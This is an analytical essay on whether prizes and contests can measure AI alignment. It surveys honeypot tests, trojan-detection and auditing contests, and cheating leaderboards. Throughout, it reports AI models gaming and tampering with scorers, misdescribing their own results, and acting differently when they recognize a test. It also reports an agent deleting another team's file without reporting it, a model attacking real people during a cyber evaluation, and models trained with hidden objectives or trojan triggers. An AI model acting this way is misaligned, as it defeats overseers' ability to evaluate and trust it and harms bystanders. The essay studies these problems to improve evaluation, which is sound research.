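People are willing to use an AI system only if its serious failures are rare. Suppose one AI agent does something its user would have forbidden once in 10,000 tasks, and a rival does so once in 20,000. On a test of 1,000 tasks, there is an 86 per cent chance that neither fails. A sponsor would need about 240,000 tasks per agent to separate the two by two standard errors, compared with 60 if their failure rates were 30 and 15 per cent. Organizers therefore build honeypots, artificial situations that tempt a system to misbehave, so that failures are frequent enough to count. The score is then useful only to the extent that behaviour under temptation predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

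People also disagree about how an AI system should behave. A shop may want its sales chatbot to push an extended warranty that the customer doesn't need, and no score can satisfy both. Even where people agree, the grader may not match their view. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to collect examples of good conduct in ethical dilemmas. Training on examples selected by a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, worked worse than training on examples that had only passed a check for misconduct. They concluded that the preference model was badly calibrated on appropriate behaviour in such situations.

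A high safety score may also reflect little more than general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues took many models and reduced each one's results on standard capability tests to a single number, the weighted sum that captures most of the variation. They then compared this number with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The two rose together on many benchmarks, including tests of moral judgement and truthfulness, so a developer could train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, the more capable models did worse.

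Those models are long out of date, but capability can now affect safety scores in another way. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models get better at recognizing tests with each generation, which makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory.

### The case for contests

Organizers argue that researchers choose problems where they can improve a measurable score. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran the SafeBench competition on the premise that metrics steer machine learning research, so safety needs good metrics of its own. Such a prize may also draw less effort away from useful work than the hospital's prize would, because an open contest can attract people who have never worked on alignment.

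The other argument is that organizers who plant a flaw in a model know exactly what entrants should find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same idea to coding and command-line tasks. It contains planted shortcuts that satisfy a task's checks but violate its purpose, and software can detect when a model takes one. Efroni planted them because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the instructions prevents shortcuts that the warning doesn't describe.

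### What the contests found

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers reasoned that if models get worse at something as they grow, training itself may be encouraging behaviour people don't want. Entrants submitted sets of questions with known answers, and the organizers ran them on several families of models, including private ones that entrants could not try. Reviewers also judged how important and surprising each task was. One winning task asked models to end a famous quotation with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending.

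The contest drew more than 80 entries. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and no first or second prizes, so they paid out less than a quarter of the prize money. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested the 11 winning tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing. Performance kept falling on only four of the tasks, and on six it fell and then recovered. The weaknesses the entrants found were real, but most were limited to models of a particular size.

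The Trojan Detection Challenge used planted flaws called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs set off. In the first contest, in 2022, entrants had to tell image classifiers with trojans from those without. The organizers could score the answers exactly because they had planted the trojans. The 2023 contest moved to language models. The organizers trained a model to give harmful outputs in response to certain phrases, then gave entrants the outputs and asked them to find the phrases. The organizers scored each entrant's phrases on how closely they matched the planted ones and how often they produced the harmful outputs.

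Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted phrases. Random sentences in a similar style did about as well. Producing the harmful outputs was much easier, because the models also responded to phrases that nobody had planted. An entrant could therefore do well on half of the score without finding any trojan. These accidental triggers are useful for learning whether a model can be made to misbehave, but not for working out whether somebody has tampered with it.

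Judges chose the winners of SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks that closed in early 2025. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each. One of the top prizes went to Cybench, which measures how well models solve hacking exercises. A rising score is a warning about what models can do, but it doesn't show whether they would do it unasked. Poser, which won one of the smaller prizes, is closer to a test of alignment. It contains 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model always behaves well and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave identically, which in practice means examining their internal workings.

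Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 had no cash prize. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high marks from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. They invented 52 quirks for these graders, such as giving higher marks to recipes that include chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them. It also exploited quirks it had read about but never practised on, which suggested it had learned the general aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

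One failure is weak evidence about what a team can do without access, but it is a warning for any sponsor who plans to audit a commercial model from outside. Researchers can also reuse a model with a known flaw. Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same puzzle, and it found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42 per cent.

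### A prize for written proposals

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered its Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize for ways to train an AI system to report what it knows, a problem that nobody knew how to score. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone while the people grading its answers still believe it is safe. Training the AI to give answers that the graders approve of could then teach it to describe what they see on the screen.

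A numerical score would have the same defect, since somebody has to mark the answers. The Center therefore invited written proposals and tried to describe a situation in which each one would fail. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, and paid $274,000 in all. None of the proposals solved the problem. Many fell into a few families, and the judges had a counterexample for each.

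Entrants had no leaderboard to tune against, and judges could consider any aspect of a proposal. Judging required a great deal of expert reading, and the result depended on how inventive the judges were. If a proposal had survived, that would have shown only that a few people had failed to think of an objection.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what happens when someone tries to improve an alignment score. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across three honeypots that gave it the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

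| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, temptation refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the reasons explained better | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on honeypots similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it hides a symptom that would otherwise have revealed the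 wider problem.

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the examples look quite unlike the test. The model trained on them did as well on the test and better on the audit. Some of this advantage may come from the quality of the answers, which differed along with the type of example. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent.

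No prize was at stake, and the researchers deliberately trained on cases like the test to see what would happen, but the result still matters for a contest sponsor. Two entrants could tie at about 1 per cent on known honeypots, one after improving its model generally and the other after training it on cases like the test. Only an audit with different situations could distinguish them, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that even their broader audits cover a finite set of failures.

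### Models that recognize a test

Human entrants always know that they are in a contest, and sponsors allow for this. In an alignment contest, the AI system may also know that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. In 96 per cent of the runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

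Figures like the 96 per cent depend on what models write down as they work, and models need to write less than they used to. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without written working, the model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably recognize a test without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

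Recognizing a test is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found that it had in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much these choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

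A model may behave better or worse in a safety evaluation than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was for, perhaps because they treated an obstacle as a puzzle to solve. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

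A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this, but the two results may agree, because the experiment revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot, saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used a single environment, and calls the post very tentative.

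If a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested, a sponsor should focus more on concealing what a contest measures than on making it realistic. That is difficult in a public contest because the rules have to explain how to win. A model that misreads the contest's purpose could also rank below one that would behave worse in use.

An incident in July 2026 shows the danger of excusing bad conduct in a test because the model thought nothing was real, as developers sometimes do. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently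 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

### Ranking models by how often they cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public table of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

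The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The last column of the table gives the number of scenarios in which a model would have to cheat every time to get that average. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios |
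|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

A single scenario could account for the difference between Astra and the two Claude models, so their order might change if Gray Swan replaced a few scenarios. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for a few scenarios to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, while Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, which suggests that a developer's choices for each model matter a good deal.

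On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan found no difference between them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A cheating rate evidently depends heavily on the tasks and on who is checking. At first, peralice thought the grading software had flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs by mistake, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

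Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. But developers know roughly what counts as cheating and can write thousands of similar scenarios, as Anthropic's researchers did for blackmail. If they trained a model on these, a low cheating rate would be accurate for scenarios of this kind but a poor guide to the model's other behavior. Cheating may also be connected with wider misconduct. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Training a model to stop cheating would not necessarily stop the other misconduct.

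Gray Swan also runs contests that pay the public to break models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent against the least. Ranking models by this rate shows how well they resist people trying to misuse them, but the top-ranked model could still do things it was not authorised to do when working unsupervised.

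### Whether distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang argue that no evaluation can stop a trained system from neglecting unscored qualities. They assume, among other things, that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation reports fewer dimensions than there are, that training makes a system respond to the evaluation, and that the system's effort is limited.

The proof assumes that some qualities earn no reward at all, which is a stronger condition than the evaluation being limited. Suppose a single overall grade weights every quality as the designer would. It satisfies the second assumption because it reports one number for many qualities, yet a system that maximizes it does exactly what the designer wants. Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one grade could cover everything and reply that it lets a system improve in only one direction, but this is no loss if the direction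 is right. Real graders seldom get the weights right, and they cannot reward what they fail to notice. But how much a given evaluation misses is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

The neglect also depends on the theorem's other assumptions. It shrinks if work on a scored quality improves an unscored one, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, and it disappears if the system already gives weight only to the designer's goal. The theorem compares a system with an ideal one that has the same budget, so an unscored quality can be neglected in this sense and still improve steadily as the budget grows. In the earlier example, with two equally important qualities and equal weight on the score and the real goal, the unscored quality received 20 per cent of the effort, where the ideal was 50 per cent. With a budget two and a half times as large, it would receive as much effort as the ideal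 system originally gave it.

A fifth assumption concerns agents that use tools. If each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools, T tools create at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities, where α is the share of pairs that interact. With α = 1, ten tools make 55 qualities and a hundred make 5,050. An evaluator who can afford one check per tool covers 18 per cent of them in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. Wang and Huang infer that the harm grows without bound as coverage falls.

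That does not follow from their model. If nothing earned a reward, a system would respond only to whatever regard it had for the designer's goal, and would divide its effort perfectly. The table extends the earlier example to many equally important qualities and shows how much of the best achievable value is lost in two cases. In the first, each scored quality earns the same reward, however many are scored. In the second, a fixed total reward is split among fewer and fewer qualities.

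| Share of qualities scored | Loss, fixed reward per quality | Loss, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

An evaluation that covers only a few things is therefore dangerous when there is strong pressure to do well on them. A contest with a large prize and one score fits this description rather well, and intensive training on a handful of measurable results may fit it too. As a simple test, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and seeing whether the unscored qualities of its work get worse.

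They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, so that beyond some point a more capable system would leave its designer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this. Test recognition works differently because it leaves the evaluation intact, but it similarly limits what an evaluator can learn.

### Problems that suit a contest

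The auditing game and the Trojan Detection Challenge scored people and methods on how well they found flaws, whereas the Frontier Hazard Tracker scores the models themselves. This difference matters more than whether a contest is labelled an alignment contest. Behaving well during the test would hardly help an auditor find a hidden objective, and the organizer already knows what that objective is. But a model that recognizes a test can change the behaviour that the score is supposed to measure.

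Finding planted objectives therefore suits a contest, provided that the organizers vary how they plant them and give no credit for accidental triggers when the task is to find the planted one. Breaking safeguards also suits a contest, since success is easy to confirm. So does detecting known kinds of cheating on new tasks, if software can recognize the cheating without a judge's opinion. None of these contests measures whether a method also works on flaws that arose on their own, but a sponsor can test the winning methods on flaws found later in released models.

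A contest is a poor way to establish that a model has no hidden aims, because the entrants may have failed to find them. It is also a poor way to decide whose intentions a system should follow when its developer and user disagree, because that is a choice with no correct answer to score entries against. For problems like eliciting latent knowledge, where even a correct solution would be hard to recognize, prize money still seems better spent on written proposals reviewed by patient judges.

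Predicting failures is a promising task for a contest, but none of these contests has included it. Entrants could examine a model before its release and forecast how often it will ignore a warning or exceed its instructions in real use. The developer would later score the forecasts against its records, much as Hsu and Arnesen compared evaluations with production. Because entrants would be scored only on accuracy, they would have no incentive to make the model look good. The sponsor would need enough usage to count rare failures and a reliable way to detect them, and it would have to let outsiders see how its product had behaved.
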